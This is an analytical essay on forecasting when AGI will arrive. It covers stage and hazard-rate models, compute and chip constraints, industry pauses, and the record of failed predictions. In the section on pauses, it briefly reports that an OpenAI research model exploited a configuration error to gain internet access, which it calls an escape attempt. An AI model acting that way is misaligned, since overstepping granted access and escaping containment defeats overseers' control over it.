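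In November 2026, METR published an investigation of progress inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI that helps with AI research, but warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement, and that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

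Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful and the acceleration depends partly on models the public has not seen. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

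### The case that the missing steps are ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks AGI probably needs several ideas about intelligence that nobody has had yet. He defines AGI as a system that can work out how to work things out, and so affect the world as much as humanity has. He roughly guesses that it has a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next ten to fifteen years and a further 40% to 45% chance over the following 45 years, with a median arrival date of around 2075.

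He suggests, but does not build, a model that averages over Erlang distributions with different numbers of steps and then adjusts for the number of people doing original research. The middle of his ranges implies a hazard rate of about 0.5% a year at first and 1.3% later. The rate rises because he thinks some ideas are missing now, and his uncertainty about how many are missing spreads the forecast over decades.

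In the 2025 exchange *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen challenged Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, who had put the chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. Demski first argued that GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil in 2018 and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn from human-written text, which is a good reason for progress to stop there. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

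Demski's second argument was about how many steps a breakthrough might need. AI companies had already changed their methods twice when the old ones were no longer enough. In 2022 they began training models on human judgements of the models' answers, and in 2024 they began rewarding chains of reasoning that led to answers a computer could check. Demski noted that such shifts came about once every two years, which left time for one or two more before AI became a major help with research. He wasn't sure this would be enough, and lowered his estimate to about 30%.

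In the stage model, the chance of reaching AGI by a given date depends heavily on the number of shifts still needed. If shifts come at a constant average rate of one every two years, the chance of at least one in five years is 92%, of at least two 71%, of at least five 11%, and of at least ten about 0.03%. Benson-Tilsen would also object to the rate, since he thinks AGI needs ideas of a kind that most researchers never have.

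The two also disagreed about what happens if AGI doesn't come soon. Benson-Tilsen asked why Demski's yearly chance should fall sharply after five years, when it might stay the same, as if each year were another draw from an urn in which 10% of the balls win. Demski answered that companies could not keep increasing spending on computing power at the same rate beyond about 2030, and that failure by then would count against the current approach. One reply in the comments was that the hazard should be "smeared out", because any resource or insight may take longer than expected to have its effect. That is a good objection to a sudden drop based on one guess about the missing steps. It is weaker against Demski's point about spending, which could slow quickly.

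Demski compared AI progress to water rising against a dam. The water has always risen exponentially, but now it is several feet deep. Benson-Tilsen compared the progress to carriages drawn by one horse, then two, four and eight. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but nobody could have pulled a skyscraper by adding horses. Using Demski's analogy, he also said that the recent rise came from opening another dam upstream, the store of human writing, and that this dam was now fully open. Demski thought the water might be enough to burst the next dam, because a model that could combine everything people already know about AI would greatly speed up research.

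Benson-Tilsen objects that benchmarks need short tasks with clear results and a repeated format. Original thought takes a long time, is hard to score and never repeats itself, so a test that is easy to run will tend to miss it. He also asks people who see a language model do something impressive to conclude both that the model is more intelligent than they expected and that the task needs less general intelligence than they thought.

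Demski worried that this makes the claim impossible to refute. If "creativity" always means whatever AI can't yet do, no completed step will ever count. Naming the steps in advance is the best protection, and Benson-Tilsen named some. He predicted that within the next few years language models would probably not invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. When a commenter later asked whether AI solutions to two open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed his mind, he answered "very little", because proving something new differs from inventing a concept that others use.

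A different sceptic in the comments thought the main weakness was agency, pointing to models that failed to run a vending-machine business or finish a Pokémon game. This commenter promised to change position if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. The 50% horizon on METR's benchmark reached that range within a year, but the 80% horizon on the real research tasks that Naam describes was still measured in minutes. The commenter had not precisely defined "realistic" or the required success rate, and whether the condition has been met depends on both.

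The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also describes an experiment in which METR tested whether AI can supply new ideas. It used a project where volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and where 82 recorded improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR let six AI models try to beat an already highly optimised record, with a budget of up to $10,000 for each run. The best two improved on it by about 1% and 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but that many of them were not very original.

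The result gives Benson-Tilsen some support, although anyone would find it hard to improve further on a polished record. The human record favours Demski, since a 33-fold improvement came from dozens of steps that each cut the time by about 4%, without a once-in-a-generation idea. But speeding up a known method is easier than finding out what AGI requires.

### No fire alarm

Even if researchers are completing the steps to AGI, people may not recognise when only one step remains. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He cites a 1968 experiment in which a student alone in a room filling with smoke reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. He says a fire alarm works by letting everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire,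 so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects evidence that AGI is near to resemble the smoke, which people can always explain away.

Yudkowsky also thinks the evidence will be poor. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and produced one three years later. If the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming, others are unlikely to do better. Yudkowsky expects that after each advance in AI, it will still be unclear how many more are needed. When he asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody could achieve within two years, only two answered.

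*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, repeats the claim. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, which Leo Szilard could warn the US government about in 1939 without being able to say that the first would be ready in six years. It says that AI might take another ten years, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow. It also notes that between 2021 and 2023 the forecasting website Metaculus moved its date for general AI from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033. Those changes show that forecasters responded to visible progress, but not that they were right to do so.

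Some of what Yudkowsky describes would happen in the stage model even if everyone could see every step. In the two-step example, the expected wait is forty years at first and twenty once the first step is complete. Because the last step has a constant hazard, the expected wait then stays at twenty years until AGI arrives, so even a perfectly informed forecaster would say "about twenty years" the day before. Forecasters could warn of a close date only if the last step were usually quick or had visible stages of its own.

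The stage model and the fire-alarm claim differ over whether anyone can tell that the last step has begun. If the steps are visible, people close to the work should forecast a higher chance of success within the next few years when one step remains than when several do. If Yudkowsky is right, their forecasts should be much the same at both times. Wright and Fermi fit his claim, but he chose them because they were surprised, so they can't show how common such surprises are. A fair test would need forecasts recorded in advance for many technologies, including ones that inventors tried and failed to build. For AGI, people would also have to agree beforehand on the steps and on what would complete each one.

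Yudkowsky's prediction about public agreement is easier to check. After METR published its result for Mythos Preview, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus looked at the same graph and called the panic misplaced. People would disagree like this if AGI were near and had no fire alarm, but also if it were decades away.

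## When the pace of research changes

If fast growth in compute raises the yearly chance of AGI, slower growth should lower it. Some forecasters think companies are expanding AI research too fast to sustain, so the yearly chance of AGI will peak during the expansion and then fall. They therefore expect AGI either by about 2030 or much later.

The career advice organization 80,000 Hours set out this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. It defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, and it attributes progress in AI to more compute and better algorithms. The compute used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about tenfold every two years, or threefold a year. Together, these give twelvefold annual growth in "effective"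 compute.

The workforce has grown quickly too. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. 80,000 Hours expects growth in these inputs to continue until at least 2028, then run into shortages of chips, electricity and people. If AI can't contribute to AI research by 2028–2032, 80,000 Hours expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall substantially. Demski expected his own estimate of the yearly chance to drop for a similar reason.

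### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose each tenfold rise in compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI. If compute grows fivefold a year, it completes about 0.7 of a tenfold rise each year, because 10^0.7 is about 5. The yearly chance of AGI is then 1 − 0.9^0.7, or about 7%. If growth slows to 60% a year, compute completes only about 0.2 of a tenfold rise each year, and the yearly chance falls to about 2%.

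Four years of research at the faster pace have a 26% chance of producing AGI. At the slower pace, compute takes fourteen years to grow by the same amount.

The yearly chance would also have been low in the early decades. By Davidson's figures, the price of compute fell tenfold eleven times between 1956 and 2020, an average of 0.17 tenfold drops a year. If spending had stayed the same every year, the yearly chance would have been just under 2%.

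A forecaster who isn't sure of the 10% hazard per step should also lower it as the steps pass without AGI. With a gamma distribution that starts at one success per ten steps (*a* = 1, *b* = 10), four fast years without AGI cut the hazard to 7.8% per step. The yearly chance after the slowdown is then 1.6% instead of 2%. Most of the fall from 7% to 1.6% comes from the slower growth rather than the lower hazard per step.

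The peak depends on counting tenfold steps. If every unit of compute had the same chance of producing AGI, the yearly chance would keep rising even after growth slowed, because compute that grows by 60% a year still provides 60% more attempts each year than the year before. 80,000 Hours favors counting tenfold steps, arguing that each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. Davidson chose to count percentage increases because of the same diminishing returns. Counting single units also led to the forecasts of 80% a year that would have failed ten times in a row.

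### The peak in published forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a forecast of when AI will be able to match or beat the best human experts on nearly every kind of mental work. The probability rises to a peak and then falls. Forethought breaks it down by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones.

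Each of these percentages becomes a hazard when divided by the probability that such AI hasn't arrived before the term begins. If it hasn't arrived by January 2029, the chance in the next term is 35/72, or 49%. If it hasn't arrived by January 2033, the chance in the term after that is 13/37, or 35%. About three years of the current term were left when he made the forecast, so the annual hazard is roughly 10% in the current term, 15% in the next and 10% in the one after. Between the last two terms, the hazard falls by much less than the original percentages, which drop from 35% to 13%.

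Assuming no major pause, 80,000 Hours gives rough odds of 40% that AI transforms the world within the next few years, 30% that this happens later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If "the next few years" end with 2029, these odds imply a chance of about 15% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. If they end with 2030, the figures are 11% and 13%. Either way, the substantial fall comes after 2035, several years later than the written argument implies. The odds are too imprecise to settle the timing, since the author admits they can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

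### How soon must growth slow?

Lack of money seems unlikely to stop growth before 2028. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has projected that the training runs possible by then will cost about $10 billion. 80,000 Hours puts the leading AI companies' revenue at around $100 billion a year, after it grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026.

A further hundredfold increase in compute would cost trillions of dollars. Companies could pay for it if AI generated trillions in revenue, but 80,000 Hours thinks AI that generated $10 trillion a year would already be close to AGI. Companies are therefore most likely to have the money for fast compute growth after 2030 if AGI has arrived or is near. If AI automates work that is easy to check but stays poor at long, ill-defined projects, revenue will stop growing. Free models will then catch up with paid ones, profits will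 shrink and investors will spend less on the next round of training.

Chip production is harder to expand. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all of the leading AI chips, which already take up around half of its most advanced capacity. Once they fill the rest, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even at maximum output, ASML might only be able to support 20% annual growth in the number of chips from 2029. If performance per chip also rises by 30% a year, compute will grow by about 50% a year, close to the slower pace in the illustration.

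The 20% figure is a projection based partly on remarks by Dylan Patel, who runs a firm that analyses the chip industry. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years, so trillions of dollars in AI revenue could pay for a much larger expansion. A war could slow growth far more suddenly. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030, which would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories.

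Electricity might also run short. 80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would bring that to 40%. Published estimates for 2028 range from 3.5% to 8.4%, so it is uncertain how much further use could grow. However, electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and companies could pay two or three times the present price.

A shortage of chips slows only one of the two inputs at first. The first two rows of the table below use 80,000 Hours' growth rates. The slower growth of algorithms in the last row and the 7% chance of AGI at the recent pace are invented.

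| Case | Annual growth of compute | Annual growth from algorithms | Effective compute | Time for two years of recent progress | Yearly chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 2 years | 7% |
| Chips run short | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 3.3 years | 4.3% |
| Both slow down | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | 6.1 years | 2.3% |

The times agree with 80,000 Hours' estimates of three to five years if only compute slows and five to seven if both do. A chip shortage alone would therefore cut the yearly chance by about two fifths, a smaller fall than "by 2030 or much later" suggests. For the chance to fall further, research on algorithms must slow too. That is plausible, because researchers need compute for their experiments, and a workforce that doubles every one to three years will eventually run out of talented people to hire. 80,000 Hours expects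 hiring to slow in the early 2030s.

Ord expects a slowdown sooner, and for a different reason. *How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025) examines reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. He argues that extra RL brings surprisingly small gains for the compute it uses, and that most of them come from letting models think for longer, which increases the compute needed for every answer. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he wrote that RL compute could still grow about tenfold before matching that of pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

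RL has since come to use most of the training compute, according to 80,000 Hours, so companies seem to have used up that tenfold increase. RL compute can now grow only as fast as total compute.

But progress in 2026 was faster than some well-informed people expected. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours essayist forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had effectively completed the set by September 2026. Mathematics is easy to check, and Ord accepts that RL works on such subjects, so this result is weak evidence about the slowdown he expects elsewhere. 80,000 Hours observes that researchers have found a new way to improve models every year or two, often just as an old one was running out. Another such discovery could postpone the slowdown.

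### If AI speeds up its own development

80,000 Hours forecasts that the yearly chance of AGI arriving will fall, with one large exception. If AI becomes good enough at AI research, it could make up for the shortage of chips and people, and three to five years of progress might then take less than a year. In the invented illustration, that much progress would give AGI a 20% to 31% chance of arriving within the year.

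AI can speed up research without keeping the acceleration going. The model by Charles Jones that Davidson uses shows what the second would take. In that model, the level of AI technology *A* improves at a rate of δ*LA*^φ, where *L* is research effort. Suppose that the number of people and computers stays fixed, but each 1% improvement in AI adds *s*% to research effort. *L* is then proportional to *A*^*s*, and dividing the rate of improvement by *A* gives

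percentage growth of *A* per year ∝ *A*^(*s* + φ − 1)

If *s* + φ is greater than 1, AI improves faster and faster, and the yearly hazard keeps rising even without more chips or staff. If *s* + φ is less than 1, help from AI reduces the slowdown but can't prevent it. With φ at 0.5, each 1% improvement in AI would have to add more than 0.5% to research effort for progress to keep speeding up.

AI companies have published figures on how much AI helps their staff, but these don't measure *s*. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. OpenAI says its most powerful internal model can do the work of a human intern. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks AI has made coders at these companies only about twice as productive. It estimates that the speed-up will reach twentyfold in 2028 if the trend continues,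 and that this would noticeably accelerate AI progress.

The surveys rely on employees' impressions of their own speed, and coding is only part of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, a fourfold speed-up in coding makes the researcher 1.6 times as productive overall. A twentyfold speed-up would raise that only to 1.9, and instant coding would raise it to 2. For larger gains, AI must also help choose experiments and interpret the results. The experiments themselves need compute, so a shortage of chips would hold back AI researchers as well as human ones.

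METR's investigation of Anthropic found a capability index rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which is better evidence that AI is speeding up research. But one acceleration of that size can't show whether *s* is above the threshold, because AI's help would produce some speed-up whether *s* was above or below it.

A forecaster who doesn't know which side we are on has to average the two cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI research has an even chance of sustaining its own acceleration from 2031, and that AGI would then have a 25% chance of arriving each year, compared with 2% otherwise. The overall chance is 13.5% in 2031, falling to 6.8% after five years without AGI and 3.5% after ten. As with the fast and slow projects, the average falls because each year without AGI makes it less likely that research is sustaining its own acceleration. "By 2030 or much later" could therefore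 be a reasonable forecast even if the supply of chips never tightened.

### What a pause does to the forecast

Companies can also slow down on purpose, and some did in 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January.

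If everyone stops work on AGI, the yearly hazard falls to zero. AGI's failure to arrive during a complete pause is no evidence about whether it will arrive later, just as a bag's absence while the belt is stopped is no evidence that the bag missed the plane. When work resumes, the chance that AGI ever arrives is the same as before the pause, and so is the chance that it arrives within a given amount of further work. But the chance that it arrives by a fixed date is lower, because less working time remains.

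A short pause has little effect. In the illustration with fivefold growth, a complete six-week halt lowers the chance of AGI in that year from 7.1% to 6.3%, and the chance over four years from 26% to 25%.

Counting calendar years through a long pause in research would make the estimated chance of AGI too low. Suppose that a worldwide halt began now and lasted ten years. Under the time-invariant Laplace's rule, the count of failed years would rise from seventy to eighty, and the chance of AGI over the following ten years would be 10/90, or 11.1%. Because no research would take place during the halt, the count should stay at seventy, which gives 10/80, or 12.5%.

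Anthropic's delay does not completely stop progress toward artificial general intelligence. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay will last six weeks or more, and that smaller experiments continuing inside the company will make up for part of it. Chip factories also keep working, so Anthropic may resume with more compute than it would have had in November. But it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, which could slow its other research for longer than the delay lasts. Rival companies have not all stopped at the same time.

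Amodei has also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. If a company produced one such model a year, a 90-day wait would stretch each cycle from twelve months to about fifteen and slow research by a fifth. The effect would probably be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. The law would mainly weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

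In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Diario TI, the limits would rise as safety techniques improved, and the first would depend on whether people can still oversee what the models do. If companies reached that limit before AGI, further progress would depend on safety research, and extra compute alone would no longer bring AGI closer. But the proposal doesn't set the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

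The reason for a pause can be evidence about AGI, even though the paused time itself is not. If airport staff stop the belt because bags are arriving faster than they can handle them, a waiting passenger has reason to hope their bag will come. OpenAI's September pause followed an escape attempt by one of its models, which is some evidence of what such models can do. Amodei said that no safety incident caused Anthropic's delay, so that delay provides less evidence.

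## Failed forecasts and dates that keep receding

Many people who doubt that AGI is near do so because they have heard the promise before. In early 2025, Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collected recent examples. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Dario Amodei expected models to start to surpass people at almost everything within two or three years. Sam Altman had reportedly told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during his new term. Axios observed that "a few years" is near enough to tantalise people, but far enough off that most will have forgotten the promise by the time someone repeats it.

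A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, complains that Amodei forecast something like AGI in two to three years, and 20 months later was still saying two to three years. The commenter compares him to Elon Musk, who said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that Tesla's cars were about a year from driving themselves. Another forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, cites earlier wrong predictions by well-known forecasters as one reason to expect a long wait.

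People have promised AGI for decades and it hasn't arrived, so, the argument goes, new promises deserve little belief. The failed forecasts could mean that AGI is less likely ever to come, or that these forecasters are unreliable. Suppose an airport employee announces every five minutes that the bags will be out in five minutes. After an hour, the passengers should ignore the announcements, but they have learned much more about the employee's reliability than about whether their bags were on the plane.

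### What missed dates do to the chance of ever

In 2011, the LessWrong post *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* asked whether people should at some point start lowering their estimates if AI still hadn't taken off. One commenter answered with the hope function, the formula for a search through equally likely places. The commenter assumed a 90% chance that people would create AI, with every year from 2000 to 2100 equally likely.

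On these assumptions, the chance that AI will ever arrive falls slowly at first, from 89% in 2011 to 82% in 2050, and is still 47% in 2090. It then drops quickly, to 15% in 2098 and zero in 2100. The commenter concluded that AI's failure to appear should lower a person's belief in its arrival only a little, unless they were highly confident that it would appear early in the range.

The discussion then turned to four other distributions. Two were bell curves centred on 2050, with standard deviations of 10 and 17 years. The wider one roughly matched a survey in which the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2050. The third had a constant hazard, with an average wait of fifty years from 2000. The fourth was an Erlang distribution with five successive breakthroughs, each taking ten years on average. The table shows the chance that AI ever arrives under each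 distribution, starting from 90%, with gaps in the original figures filled in by the same method.

| No AI by | Even spread | Narrow bell curve | Wider bell curve | Constant hazard | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 86% | 90% | 89% | 83% | 88% |
| 2050 | 82% | 82% | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| 2070 | 73% | 17% | 52% | 69% | 61% |
| 2080 | 64% | 1% | 26% | 65% | 47% |
| 2099 | 8% | under 0.1% | 2% | 55% | 22% |
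| Year the chance drops below half | 2089 | 2062 | 2071 | 2110 | 2078 |

The columns differ because the effect of waiting depends on how much of the forecast's probability lay in the years that have passed, rather than on the number of years. If *S* is the share still ahead, the chance that AGI ever arrives is 0.9*S*/(0.1 + 0.9*S*), which falls to one half when *S* is 1/9. The narrow bell curve reaches that point in 2062 and the even spread in 2089. In the desk analogy, the forecaster with the narrow curve has opened nearly all the drawers by 2070, while the one with the even spread still has thirty out of a hundred to open.

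One commenter was surprised that belief falls faster with five stages than with one. This happens because long and short delays partly cancel across several stages. The total wait has a standard deviation of about 22 years with five stages, compared with 50 years for a single stage with the same average. More stages therefore concentrate the forecast around its central years, leaving less probability once those years have passed.

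All these calculations hold the shape of the forecast fixed, so any lost probability goes to "never". But a forecaster whose narrow range has passed may have been wrong only about the timing. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI will come, and divides that 90% equally between the narrow bell curve and the constant hazard. If AGI has not arrived by 2080, their probability that it ever will falls to 48%, compared with 1% for someone who put the full 90% on the narrow curve. The difference arises because the missed date mostly discredits the narrow curve. A missed date is therefore strong evidence against AGI only for someone who was sure both that the reasoning behind the date was right and that there was no later route to AGI.

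### The record of past predictions

The most famous failed promises come from the first two decades of AI research. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of them to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, confirms that some of the founders were far too optimistic. Marvin Minsky, for example, wrote in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

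But Muehlhauser also found that later writers often exaggerate the early hype. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied saying it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some kinds of manual work and problem solving.

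A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty. The most common forecast, more than fifty years, has not been proven wrong.

The best-known study of the whole record of forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They reduced each of 95 predictions made since 1950 to a single year for human-level AI. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions probably had the same flaws as the failed ones. They had reasons to expect this,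 since experts usually do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and AGI forecasters get almost no feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life. In a cleaned version of the data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found almost no correlation between people's ages and how many years away they predicted AI would be.

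Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. The spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or some other argument. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

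Armstrong then sorted the predictors by occupation. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. He warned that the data were very sparse. The people most committed to building AGI gave the earliest dates, but this doesn't show whether they were better informed or just more hopeful.

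AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions, which is that short forecasts fail first. Suppose equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2011, all three of the 1980 dates have passed, along with two of the 1990 dates and one of the 2000 dates. Half of the failures are ten-year forecasts, although only a third of all the forecasts were for ten years. If the failed forecasts nevertheless resemble the full set, recent predictions must differ from older ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

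AI Impacts also found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years ahead. The six from before 1980 were all unusually early, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if they came from the same distribution as the others.

The sample is skewed toward a few groups. About 70% of the individual forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts found that survey respondents tend to give dates about a decade later than similar people do in public statements, perhaps because people with exciting forecasts are more eager to announce them.

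Forecasters in different decades who all say "about twenty years" may be ignoring what happened in between. But AI Impacts points out that some reasonable starting beliefs lead to the same number of years no matter when the forecast is made.

### How fast should a date recede?

We can work out how far a forecast should move when the only news is that AGI hasn't arrived. Let *m* be the median date at time *t*, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. In the earlier notation, *G* is the survival probability with every doubt included, so *G*(*m*) is half of *G*(*t*). As time passes, both sides of this equation must fall at the same speed. The left side falls at the density at *m* multiplied by the speed at which *m* moves, and the right side falls at half the density at *t*. Rearranging, and writing *r* for the overall hazard rate, gives

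years the median date recedes per year of waiting = *r*(*t*) / *r*(*m*)

While AGI has not arrived, a forecaster's median date recedes at a rate, in years per year, equal to the current hazard rate divided by the hazard rate at the median date. The date recedes by less than a year each year if the forecaster expects the hazard to rise, and by more than a year if they expect it to fall.

| Forecast | Median date after a year without AGI | Wait remaining |
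|---|---|---|
| Even spread over a known window | Half a year later | Half a year shorter |
| Constant hazard | One year later | Unchanged |
| Gott's rule | Two years later | One year longer |

If AGI is certain to arrive and equally likely to do so at any time from 2000 to 2100, the median date is 2050 at the start and 2060 after twenty years without AGI. With a known constant hazard of about 3.5% a year, the median date is always twenty years away until AGI arrives. Under Gott's rule, the median remaining wait equals the time already waited, so someone counting from 1956 would in 1976 have predicted 1996, and in 2026 would predict 2096.

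When a forecast spreads AGI's possible arrival evenly over a period, the median date recedes by half a year for each year without AGI. Allowing for the chance that AGI never comes doesn't change this rate, but it can eventually leave the forecast with no median date. With the 90% prior from the LessWrong discussion, the median starts at about 2056 and recedes until 2089. The chance that AGI will ever come then drops below half, so there is no longer a date by which it is more likely than not to have arrived.

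The mathematician I. J. Good was an early forecaster whose date moved quickly. In 1962, according to Muehlhauser, he guessed that machines would bring about an explosion in science by 1978. In 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had receded by sixteen years in eight, or two years per year, which is the rate under Gott's rule. Two guesses can't show how he reasoned, and he may simply have learned that the problem was harder than he thought. But a forecaster whose date recedes by more than a year per year isn't necessarily confused.

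Forecasters who always say "twenty years" can therefore be consistent, but their forecasts can still be bad. If the median wait really is twenty years, the chance of seventy years without AGI is 9%, which is unlucky but not absurd. If the median wait for self-driving cars had been one year throughout the decade of Musk's forecasts, the chance of ten years without them would have been about one in a thousand. Someone with that record should have concluded long before the decade ended that the hazard was much lower than they thought, and moved the predicted date back by more than a year each year.

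Amodei's case is much milder. If "two to three years" means a median of two and a half years with a constant hazard, there is a 63% chance that nothing will have arrived after 20 months, so repeating the forecast then would be reasonable.

A missed date counts more against a forecaster who gave a higher probability that AGI would arrive by then. If the forecaster gave a 50% chance and a rival was certain that AGI would not arrive by that date, the miss halves the odds that the forecaster is right rather than the rival. If the forecaster gave a 95% chance, the miss divides those odds by twenty. Every forecast date for AGI that has passed without AGI is a failure of some kind, but counting these failures ignores the probabilities. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see half of their median dates pass without the predicted event.

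Some recent forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei has also said that AI resembling a country of highly intelligent people will almost certainly come no later than 2030.

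Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median forecast of 2030 for expert-level AI, according to Forethought, although many readers took the scenario's title as a prediction. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives such AI only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. If 2027 passes without such AI, his forecast should change only a little, but Forethought expects some people to treat the whole view as discredited.

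### Changes of belief that forecasters can foresee

A forecaster who can already see that next year's date will probably be later can still keep the current date without violating the laws of probability. Those laws require today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

The passenger at the carousel initially puts the chance that the bag made the flight at 50%. The bag has a 1/4 chance of appearing within five minutes, which would raise this estimate to 100%, and a 3/4 chance of not appearing, which would lower it to 1/3. The expected estimate after five minutes is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as now. The passenger can predict that the estimate will probably fall, but has no reason to lower it in advance, because a less likely but larger rise balances the fall.

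An expected change in a forecast is a reason to revise it now only if the change remains after averaging over the possible outcomes. A forecaster who says "two to three years" and assumes a constant hazard should think there is a 63% chance that they will be saying the same thing in 20 months, and a 37% chance that AGI will have arrived first. If they privately think the chance of repeating themselves is 95%, their stated date is too early and they should change it today.

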